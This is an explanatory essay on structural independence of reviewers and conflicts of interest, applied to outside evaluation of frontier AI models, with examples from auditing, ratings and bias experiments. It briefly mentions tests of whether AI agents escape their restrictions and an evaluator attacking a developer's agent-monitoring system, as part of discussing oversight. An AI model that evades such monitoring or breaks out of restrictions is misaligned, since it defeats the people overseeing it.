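# Structural Independence of Reviewers as a Safeguard Against Biased Reporting

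## What it means for a reviewer to be independent

People and organisations with a stake in a result tend to report it in their own favour, often without noticing. One safeguard is structural independence, which means having the result checked by someone the reporting side cannot easily choose, reward, silence or ignore, whatever the character of the people involved. Company auditing, medical research, banking supervision and food inspection all use some version of it, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to let outside reviewers work on their premises.

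Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model in two weeks, ahead of a rival. Its safety staff have tested the model and report to the board that it is safe. An *interested party* is a person or organisation that gains or loses by what a report says. The company is one, and so are the staff if they own shares or expect a bonus at launch. A *reviewer* is whoever checks the claim, such as an auditor, inspector, evaluator, committee or single officer.

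The tests behind such a report are AI evaluations, which are structured trials of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. A tester might ask the model hundreds of times for help with a weapon, or give it a long programming task and watch whether it breaks out of its restrictions. Developers run most of these tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then its safeguards, while third parties confirm or supplement their work. *Third-party evaluators* are organisations outside the company that test its models or check its safety claims. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Others are commercial firms, and several governments run their own institutes.

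Until recently these outsiders mostly worked through a remote interface, often on the finished model and, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), shortly before its public release. Testing this late misses dangers that arise while the company is still using the model internally. An *embedded evaluator* instead works inside the company, with access to non-public systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

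### Three ways a report can lean

A report is biased when it favors its author's interests more than a report written from the same evidence by someone without a stake would. Suppose the company's staff made 200 dangerous requests and the model gave some help with 12.

The crudest form of bias is a false statement, such as reporting that a model gave no potentially dangerous answers when it gave 12. Biased judgement is subtler. The report might include all 12 answers but conclude that they were too vague to help anyone, when a disinterested expert would have called four of them dangerous. AI evaluations leave a lot of room for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the confidential evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations. Reporting can also be selective. Staff might run five series of tests,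 find that the model did badly in two, and accurately describe only the other three. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research* lists a similar problem, unpublished negative results from industry-sponsored trials, among the practices that could undermine public confidence.

Each form of biased reporting requires something different from a reviewer. Anyone with the test log can catch the false number. A reviewer can catch the missing series only after learning that it exists. Shaded judgement is the hardest to catch, because the only check on it is a second competent person who reads the 12 answers independently and has no reason to want them to be harmless.

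### Conflict of interest, and independence in fact and appearance

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a reviewer's own interest gives them a reason to report inaccurately, whether or not it changes the report. This definition follows the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which treats a conflict as a set of circumstances that create a risk to judgement. A scrupulous safety researcher with share options therefore has a conflict, and saying so does not question the researcher's honesty. Not every interest is a conflict, however. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* points out that conflicts of interest are a problem for people who make expert judgements on behalf of others. An engineer who badly wants the launch to happen but has no part in the safety report has an interest but no conflict.

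The National Academies reject judging researchers by their motives or by the merits of their decisions, though this might seem fairer. Outsiders usually cannot infer a motive from many small judgements, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a decision cannot assess its merits either, and those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred. The company's board is in this position, since it cannot reconstruct why a tester marked answer number seven as vague.

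Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, or independence of mind, is a state of mind free from influence. Independence in appearance is what an impartial observer can confirm. IFAC's *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, judges it by how the matter would look to a reasonable and informed third party. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme, who should not audit that programme, however fair-minded.

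The same test gives awkward results in AI, where the field is small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to recuse itself. This argument is about appearance and gives no evidence that METR softened a finding. But appearance matters because it is the only half of independence that a report's readers can check, which is why the National Academies object to policies that treat a "perceived" conflict as milder than an "actual" one.

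A reviewer is structurally independent if they do not depend on the interested party for their appointment, pay, future prospects, access, publication or power to act. Readers judging a reviewer's independence should look at each of these.

### The six levers

Suppose a company's board is uneasy and asks for an outside review before a launch. The company can still bias the result in six ways without anyone lying.

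Evaluation firms differ in method and strictness, so a manager who sounds out three of them soon learns which is most likely to call the company's model safe. Hiring that firm is *opinion shopping*, even if the firm is sincere. AI companies normally choose their own reviewers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. Companies can also choose when to be reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

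A reviewer's independence depends partly on how it is paid. The clearest conflict of interest is a fee that depends on a favourable finding, which the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out. A flat fee creates a weaker incentive to please the company, but the reviewer still knows who is paying. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies supply.

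An evaluator who has already been paid may still hope for another contract from the developer, and an individual tester may hope for a job there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which an evaluation counts as independent, misses pending job offers. Its employment check covers only evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that during METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

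A company can bias a review by controlling what the reviewer sees. For example, it might hand over the finished model and the three series of tests that went well, but withhold the training records and the other two series. The reviewer then writes an honest report based on incomplete evidence, and readers are less likely to suspect the omission because an outsider signed the report.

*Controlling what the reviewer publishes.* Companies usually want a *redaction right*, a contractual right to have information removed from the evaluator's report before publication. They have good reasons, since a full report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but they can use the same right to remove the 12 dangerous answers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking significant control over what evaluators may publish. In METR's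 assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions.

The company can decide whether the finding has any effect. If the evaluator reports that four of the answers were dangerous, the company can file the report and still launch on the planned day.

A company often has several kinds of control over a reviewer at once. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, without the access that a proper evaluation needs and without any formal expectation that the work would inform the decision to release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* therefore asks readers not to regard either model as "audited". Because the companies controlled disclosure, access and the use of the results, the evaluators' integrity could do little for outsiders.

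A reviewer can be biased even when a company holds none of the six levers. The levers describe what an interested party can do to a reviewer, but reviewers also have attachments of their own. The US government's auditing standards, which GAO publishes, list political and social convictions as a threat to independence, along with close or long relationships with the people under audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable and political or ideological ones as harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who thinks the company is the most responsible one in a dangerous industry might soften a finding without being pressured. Reviewers can also have reasons to be too harsh. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026 and in which OpenAI's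 rival Anthropic had invested the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, one of Goodfire's owners might welcome an unfavourable report on OpenAI.

### Three arrangements that change the reviewer's position

Institutions have mostly addressed this problem in three ways. One is to have the reviewer report to a committee outside management. The best-known form is the *audit committee*, a group of board members that hires and pays the auditor and receives the auditor's reports. US law requires listed companies to have one. In the example, the evaluator would answer to such a committee instead of the executive who promised the launch date.

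A *blocking role* is a position whose holder can stop or delay a decision, not only advise on it. Charnock and colleagues cite a very clear example from American meat production, where nobody may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. Similarly, an AI company could require a safety officer's signature before it releases a model.

An *information barrier* is a set of rules that stops information and pressure from passing between functions with conflicting interests inside one organisation. A company could bar its product team from contacting the testers before their report is final and from deciding the testers' bonuses. Evaluation firms also need barriers if they sell other services. Accenture, for example, helps businesses and governments deploy AI across many industries, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*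 (2026). The people who judge a model's safety should not have to think about their colleagues' sales.

| Lever | Committee outside management | Blocking role | Information barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reviewer | Passes from management to the committee | Stays | Sales side loses it, employer keeps it |
| Paying the reviewer | Passes to the committee | Stays | Sales side loses it, employer keeps it |
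| Future work | Passes to the committee | Stays | Sales side loses it, employer keeps it |
| What the reviewer sees | Stays with management | Weaker, since the reviewer can withhold consent until satisfied | Stays, and may narrow further |
| What the reviewer publishes | Stays inside the company | Stays | Stays |
| Effect of the finding | Reaches people who can act but need not | Removed | Stays |

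The committee column looks strongest, but its directors still belong to the interested party and would also like the model to sell. Its advantage is that the person with the most to lose from a delay no longer picks the reviewer. Giving a reviewer the power to block a launch gives the company a new reason to use the controls it still has over the reviewer, such as appointing someone who signs easily. A federal meat inspector avoids this problem because the plant neither appoints nor pays the inspector, but a safety officer on the company's payroll does not. Barriers have a drawback too, because a rule that keeps sales pressure away from the testers can also keep away facts they need, such as how customers plan to use the model.

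None of the three gives the public a right to read anything. For embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore asks for both unfiltered communication with the company's board and publication subject only to a limited, time-bound redaction process.

### Remedies that leave the conflict in place

Professional ethics, training, disclosure and penalties work differently from structural independence. They try to secure an honest report from a tester who still owns shares in the company, reports to a boss there and hopes for promotion.

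Ethics and training rely on the tester to resist bias. GAO requires its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, which helps against temptations they can recognise. It helps less with *motivated reasoning*, the habit of judging evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion one wants, because people usually do this without noticing. A tester who sincerely finds the 12 answers vague would not know of any bias to report.

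Disclosure leaves the reader to judge how much a conflict matters. The board learns that the testers own shares, but not how far to discount the word "safe". Disclosure also relies on the conflicted person to report the conflict. Physicians and researchers have failed to disclose substantial payments from drug companies despite rules requiring it, which the Institute of Medicine lists among the field's recurring problems. Recusal goes further by taking the decision away from the conflicted person, which makes it a small-scale structural remedy. Under the American heart associations' rules for writing treatment guidelines, which Bak-Coleman cites, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

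Penalties work best against false statements, because an investigator can compare the reported zero with the 12 in the log. They work less well against shaded judgement, because the only evidence is usually an opinion that turned out wrong, and the investigator would have to prove what the tester was thinking. Selective reporting falls in between, and penalizing it depends on whether any rule required the company to report all five series.

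Practical considerations still support these weaker remedies, above all disclosure. Charnock and colleagues support rotating evaluators between reviews and requiring a waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed, but they also note that such measures can make recruitment harder and lose knowledge of the company's systems. They think excluding everyone with past ties to a leading AI developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. Some of the people best able to judge whether the 12 answers were dangerous will have worked for the company or for the rival it is trying to beat.

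## The theoretical case for relying on position instead of intentions

A board that wants an accurate safety report can look for a reviewer of good character, or it can put an ordinary reviewer in a position where they would gain little by slanting the report. The first reason to rely on position is that a board can observe and change a reviewer's position more easily than their character.

### A simple model of misreporting

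Suppose an evaluator privately thinks that four of the AI model's answers were dangerous and is deciding whether to call them vague. As an illustration, say that the evaluator misreports when

*B* > *qP* + *k*

Here *B* is the benefit of pleasing the client, such as another contract. *q* is the chance that someone detects the misreport, and *P* is the penalty if they do, including damage to the evaluator's reputation. *k* is the evaluator's reluctance to mislead, expressed as the amount of money it would take to overcome it.

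Suppose a favourable report would bring the evaluator $300,000 of further work. An evaluator who slants the report has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost them $2 million, so the expected penalty is $100,000. If the evaluator's scruples are worth another $100,000, the two deterrents total $200,000, which is less than the $300,000 gain, so the evaluator slants the report.

Better training might raise *k* above $200,000, but the board cannot confirm that it did, because an evaluator with no scruples would claim to hold the same values. Alternatively, a committee outside management could award the next contract without regard to the finding. If that cuts *B* to $50,000, even an evaluator with no scruples reports honestly, because the expected penalty is twice the benefit. The board can check this change by reading the contract.

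Heavier penalties are also observable, but their deterrent effect depends on detection. An investigator with the test log can catch a false number, but a shaded judgement leaves almost no evidence. If *q* is 0.5% instead of 5%, the $2 million penalty has an expected cost of only $10,000. To deter an evaluator without scruples from pursuing the original $300,000, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million, which a small evaluation firm could not pay.

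Laboratory experiments have found motivated reasoning in people with a stake in the answer. It undermines both scruples and penalties, because the evaluator feels no reluctance and nobody is likely to detect the error. Both *k* and *q* therefore fall towards zero, leaving only *B*. Applying the inequality here is a stretch, since strictly it describes a deliberate choice, and a sincere evaluator doesn't consciously weigh *B*, which instead acts as a pressure on judgement. But removing the prospect of the next contract removes that pressure whether the bias is deliberate or sincere.

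The distinction between position and intentions is imperfect. A board can verify fees, shareholdings and job offers, but not friendship, political conviction or the hope of a future job. Scruples also remain useful, because structural changes rarely reduce *B* to zero.

### Other clients as a bond

Economists have studied this problem mostly in auditing, where companies pay the firms that check their accounts. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Independence mainly affects whether an auditor reports a breach, because one with nothing to gain from silence may still miss it through lack of skill or access.

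*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's explanation of why auditors might stay silent, which starts from a learning curve. Suppose the first audit of a company costs the auditor $1 million, and later ones cost $700,000 because the auditor now knows the business. Auditors competing for the client might bid $800,000 a year, lose $200,000 in the first year and then recover it at $100,000 a year. Economists call that yearly surplus a client-specific quasi-rent, which is income above avoidable cost that lasts only as long as the client stays. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave, even when the fee does not depend on the finding.

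The auditor's income from other clients gives it a reason to report a breach. Those clients pay for a signature that investors trust, so they may leave if they learn that the auditor concealed one. An auditor with 51 such clients would risk $5 million a year to protect $100,000, while an auditor with only two would risk the same amount it was protecting. DeAngelo's argument treats the income from other clients as a collateral bond against cheating. In the inequality above, the quasi-rent from the client under audit is part of *B*, and the quasi-rents from the others are part of *P*. Larger firms should therefore be more independent, other things equal.

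*Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) also treats diversified fee income as the key private incentive for quality. A regulator can see what share of a firm's income comes from one client, so it can limit that share without judging anyone's character.

Simunic and Stein doubted several steps in the argument. Nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and DeAngelo had largely ignored why some clients would want a better audit than others. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. The evidence in 1986 was suggestive but inconclusive. In one study they reviewed, 51 listed companies had switched between a large and a smaller audit firm in the 1970s. Share prices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the changes were not statistically significant.

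The bond also belongs to the firm, not to the people who do the work. A partner whose career rests on one large client may have much more to lose from that client's departure than the firm does. Specialised AI evaluators have a more basic problem, because there are only a handful of leading developers to work for. Losing one would cost an evaluator a large part of its income, and the few remaining clients would be a small bond. A big consulting firm has many more clients, but most of them buy other services and may not care how strictly it tests AI models.

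### Collusion between the reviewer and the reviewed

The people under review can also offer favours of their own. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole modelled an organisation with three levels: a principal who owns the enterprise, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who observes the agent for the principal.

In Tirole's model, the agent knows how easy the job is and gains if the principal thinks it is harder. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If the supervisor hides it and the agent shares the gain, both benefit at the principal's expense. The agent might reward the supervisor with money, an easier working life, a later favour or a good reference.

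The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor more for disclosure than the supervisor would receive from the agent for silence. Suppose concealment is worth $100,000 to the agent, and hiding a side payment uses up a fifth of it. The supervisor would then receive at most $80,000 for staying silent, so a slightly larger reward is enough. But the supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk, and a reward that arrives only when proof turns up makes the supervisor's income uncertain. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the resulting contract as a compromise between giving the supervisor incentives and providing insurance against bad luck.

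Structural rules can make this cheaper. Rotating supervisors, banning gifts and requiring a waiting period before a supervisor may join the agent's firm make favours harder to deliver. If such rules used up 70% of the side payment instead of 20%, the principal could match what remained with $30,000. Like a change in the next contract, these rules reduce the gain from misreporting without trying to make the supervisor more honest.

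Tirole also argued that coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to a supervisor who accepts payment to stop monitoring altogether. Such a supervisor has no findings to hide, so the deal is hard to expose by comparing reports with evidence. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Reviewing an AI company's internal systems can take experts weeks, so a board could not assume that this condition holds.

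The remedy depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can forge proof. If the supervisor could invent evidence, a reward for bad news would encourage them to do so. Many findings about AI models are judgements, such as whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon, and an evaluator who earned a bonus for each dangerous answer would have a reason to find more of them. For such judgements, reducing what the evaluator gains from either conclusion is safer than outbidding the company.

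### Opinion shopping with honest reviewers

A company can obtain a biased report even when every reviewer is honest and competent. Suppose a product's true hazard score is 10 and the company may sell it only if a reviewer measures 9 or less. Each reviewer measures with some error, and their readings follow a normal distribution centred on the true score with a standard deviation of 2.

The limit of 9 lies half a standard deviation below the truth, so a single reviewer passes the product about 31% of the time. If the company instead consults five reviewers whose errors are unrelated and submits only the lowest reading, the product fails only if all five measure more than 9. Each does so with probability 0.69, so all five do with probability 0.69⁵, or about 0.16. The product therefore passes about 84% of the time, and the lowest reading averages 7.7.

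| Reviewers consulted | Chance of a pass, standard deviation 2 | Average lowest reading, standard deviation 2 | Chance of a pass, standard deviation 0.5 | Average lowest reading, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10.0 | 2% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 52% | 8.9 | 4% | 9.7 |
| 3 | 67% | 8.3 | 7% | 9.6 |
| 5 | 84% | 7.7 | 11% | 9.4 |

Ethics training would not help here, because none of the reviewers did anything wrong. If a board saw all five readings and averaged them, the product would falsely pass only about 13% of the time, rather than 84%. The rate depends on who decides which readings count, even though the same honest reviewers took the readings in both cases.

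If someone other than the company assigns one reviewer at random, the chance of a pass goes back to 31%. Field experiments have tried this with working auditors. Random assignment works only if the company has to accept the first report. If it could discard unwelcome reports and request another random reviewer each time, up to five reviewers in all, it would again pass 84% of the time. Random assignment also does not make the individual reviewer more accurate. A 31% chance of passing a product that should fail is still high, and reducing it takes better measurement or more reviewers.

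Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, built a model of this kind for credit ratings. The issuer of an asset can observe several ratings and disclose only the most favourable one before auctioning the asset. Agencies give simple assets similar ratings, so shopping gains the issuer little, but their ratings of complex enough assets differ, which makes shopping worthwhile. The two halves of the table show the same effect. With a standard deviation of 0.5, consulting five reviewers lowers the average submitted reading by 0.6, compared with 2.3 when reviewers disagree more.

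Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, but the inflated ratings that contributed to the financial crisis appeared only shortly before it. The conflict of interest alone could not explain this timing, so Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that growing complexity had triggered the bias. If they are right, a conflict of interest can do little damage for decades and then become serious because the thing under review gets harder to judge. AI evaluation seems exposed to this, since its methods are unsettled and experts can read the same evidence in several ways.

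The example depends on the reviewers' errors being unrelated. If all five ran the same tests and made the same mistakes, the company would gain little by choosing among them. It also depends on readers taking the submitted reading at face value. A board that knew the company had consulted five reviewers could lower the limit from 9 to about 7.1, which would bring the chance of a pass back to 31%.

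Boards rarely know how many reviewers a developer could consult. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and choose which of the extra results to disclose. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively, the sender always does worse than if it could bind itself to the announced experiment alone. Because suspicion can hurt the developer too, a developer that cannot otherwise prove it stopped at one reviewer may have a selfish reason to let someone else choose that reviewer.

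### When sceptical readers are enough

Readers who can discount a biased source may not need an independent reviewer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when this is true for verifiable information, which an interested party can withhold but not falsify.

Suppose a product's hazard score is 6, 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability. The company has proof of the true score and wants the board's estimate to be as low as possible. If the company publishes nothing, the board might begin by assuming the average, 9. A company with a score of 6 or 8 would do better to publish. The board would then infer from silence that the score is 10 or 12, which average 11, so a company with a score of 10 would publish too. Only a company with a score of 12 has no reason to publish, so the board can treat silence as proof of the worst score and always learns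 the true score, even though the company acts only in its own interest.

Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a decision-maker may not need competing sources if it is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. In the example, the board has to know that the company tested the product and which result the company wants, and it has to draw the right conclusion from silence.

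These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose that half of all companies never ran the test and cannot prove it. A company with a score of 10 or 12 can now pass for one with nothing to publish. If a company publishes nothing, the board's best estimate of its score is then about 9.7, which makes a company with a score of 12 look more than two points better than it is. Scepticism still helps, but it is no longer enough to reveal the true scores.

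Selective reporting of AI tests falls into this gap. A board that does not know the staff ran five series of tests cannot hold the two missing ones against them. The argument also does not cover shaded judgement, because readers cannot verify a claim like "too vague to help anyone". An independent reviewer could therefore help just by certifying how many series the company ran. Sceptical readers could then draw their own conclusions about the ones it left out, though they would still need someone else to read the 12 answers.

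### Opposed advocates

Courts often rely on two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Milgrom and Roberts found that this can work even for an unsophisticated decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side wants to reveal what the other wants to hide. Competition does not have this effect when the parties want the same thing. For example, two AI developers that both prefer a lax safety standard would both keep quiet about the evidence for a strict one.

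In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offered a reason, based on the effort of finding evidence, to prefer partisans even when a neutral investigator is available. Suppose a board can launch a product, ban it, or keep it in limited testing if the evidence is balanced or missing. One search has a 50% chance of finding evidence for launching, and a separate search has a 50% chance of finding evidence for a ban. The board cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on the decision that follows.

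A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the board reaches a firm decision has no reason to search both sides. Searching one side produces a firm decision half the time, and so does searching both, because when both searches succeed the findings cancel out and the product stays in testing. Also paying the investigator for a balanced outcome would not help, since doing nothing leads to one. With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who does not search never wins, and one who searches wins a quarter of the time, so a large enough bonus gets both searches done.

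*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision. It finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposing sides. This is plausible because someone who already cares about the outcome needs less pay to look for evidence.

The advocacy model seriously challenges the idea that a reviewer should have no stake. But it does not support relying on good intentions, since advocates work hard because of the position the board gives them. Anthropic, a rival developer, had invested in Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would look worse as a neutral reviewer but might look better as an open opponent assigned to find faults.

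For the model to apply to an AI launch, somebody has to argue against the launch with resources and access similar to the company's. The company has the test log, the staff who ran the tests and a budget for making its case. An outside critic who can only query the finished model cannot match that, and the people who would bear the risk have nobody inside the company to represent them. The decision-maker must also be willing to listen to both sides, and a board whose members all want the product to sell is not neutral.

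### What managers tell an independent board

Independence can also reduce what a reviewer learns. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. An executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can also use that information to intervene. Because an independent board monitors more strictly, the executive may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

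DeAngelo's definition of audit quality makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose a friendly board learns of 90% of serious problems because managers confide in it, and acts on 60% of those. It deals with 54% of all serious problems. An independent board that acts on every problem it learns of, but learns of only half, deals with 50%. The friendly board does slightly better despite being more biased. If the independent board had a right to inspect records and thereby learned of 80% of problems, it would deal with all of those and do better than the friendly board.

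The argument therefore depends on managers controlling the flow of information, and on the same people giving advice and monitoring. A reviewer who only monitors has no advice to offer in exchange for candour, so managers have little reason to volunteer information, however friendly the reviewer is. This makes a guaranteed right of access more important for an outside evaluator than for a board. That right only partly solves the problem, because an evaluator may not know which record to ask for until an employee mentions it.

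Later work has developed the case for friendly boards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a model in which shareholders who want the chief executive to communicate typically choose a friendly board and also grant the executive generous equity. The equity reduces the executive's tendency towards empire building, or expanding the company beyond what is good for its owners. The model predicts friendly boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage. This fits an AI developer whose staff understand its systems far better than its directors do.

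Equity brings an executive's interests closer to those of shareholders, but this may not protect people outside the company, because shareholders may also gain from launching two weeks before a rival. A friendly board and a well-rewarded executive could exchange information freely and still agree to take a risk that other people would bear.

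## Controlled experiments on interested judgement, in people and in AI models

The misreporting model describes deliberate distortion better than it describes sincere bias. Psychologists have tested whether people can ignore a stake in the outcome when they try. They assigned participants to a side, paid them to be accurate anyway, and measured how accurate they were.

### The motorcycle lawsuit

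The best-known of these experiments, by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The motorcyclist is suing the driver for $100,000. Two participants, one playing each party, read the same 27 pages of testimony and know that their material is identical. Before negotiating, each privately guesses how much a real judge awarded after reading the same case. The judge awarded $30,560.

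*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Autor, 2006), gives the payments in the 1995 version. Participants earned an extra $1 if their guess fell within $5,000 of the award. Each $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 to them, and every five minutes without agreement cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees. Nobody could gain by exaggerating the guess, since the other party never saw it and the judge had already ruled.

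*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants' on average. In the paper's own experiment, the 39 pairs who settled had guesses about $6,600 apart on average, while the ten pairs who failed to settle were $41,800 apart.

In the 1995 experiment, some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guess. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein review this work in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) and report that learning the role late greatly reduced the bias, and that almost all the pairs who learned their roles late settled quickly. Participants who knew their side also rated its arguments as more convincing to a neutral third party. The bias therefore seems to enter while people are reading the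 evidence, before they decide what to report. This is a problem for auditors and AI evaluators, who nearly always know who hired them before they start reading.

Researchers tried several ways of removing the bias. Paying participants for accurate guesses had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. In another trial, researchers described the bias in detail and tested participants to make sure they understood it. Participants then expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves would be immune.

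Listing the weaknesses in one's own case did reduce the bias. Babcock and colleagues ran the lawsuit experiment with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their course grade, and asked half of the pairs to do this. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award was $4,676 in those pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. So a specific task can reduce the bias even though a general warning cannot. But the instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, so some participants may simply have moved their guess in the direction the experimenters suggested.

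The 1995 experiment may also have overestimated the effect. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing their role. This supports the explanation more strongly than it supports the original effect size.

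### Paying agents to be impartial

Unlike a party to a lawsuit, a reviewer only works for someone who has a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether that is enough to bias judgement. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value in reports that went to both sides.

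Each agent was then told to be as impartial as possible in writing a second valuation, which only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of that figure. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

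The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their private valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates accounted for roughly an eighth of the actual gap. In a similar experiment with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

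The form of payment mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains or losses, and others hoped for up to $10 of future business at the client's discretion. These differences did not significantly change the agents' private valuations. Even the flat-fee agents favoured their client, though they had nothing to gain by it. The other experiment paid everyone a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. The valuations of the two sides' agents still differed by $5.2 million, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased than the rest, but this could be due to chance.

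These results suggest that a flat fee is not enough to make a reviewer neutral, although in the misreporting model a flat-fee agent has a *B* of zero and should report honestly. But the experiment does not show that money is harmless, because it had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, too few to detect a moderate effect. The agents had also just been advising one side. A reviewer who never has to argue for the client might find it easier to be impartial, but the experiment had no such group for comparison.

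### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues used findings like these in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) to explain how respectable auditors came to approve false accounts. In the process they call *moral seduction*, pressure to slant conclusions builds so gradually that most professionals do not notice it.

In their illustration, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor, who would otherwise have to explain the earlier decision, lets it pass. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the two are actively covering up what they did. The auditor never faced the single choice between honesty and fraud that ethics training usually prepares people for.

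Several mechanisms drive the process, including motivated reasoning. People also tend to adopt the views of whoever they must answer to when they know those views, and an auditor knows what the client wants to hear. Refusing to sign also causes an immediate quarrel with people the auditor sees every day, whereas a lawsuit over signing is uncertain and years away, and the investors who would lose money are strangers.

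If this account is right, a professional's sincere denial of bias is weak evidence of impartiality. In 2000 the chairman of a committee of the American accountants' institute told regulators that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", and he may well have believed it. Investigators who look for an incriminating email will also miss most of the problem, because people who are unaware of their bias have no corrupt intention to write down.

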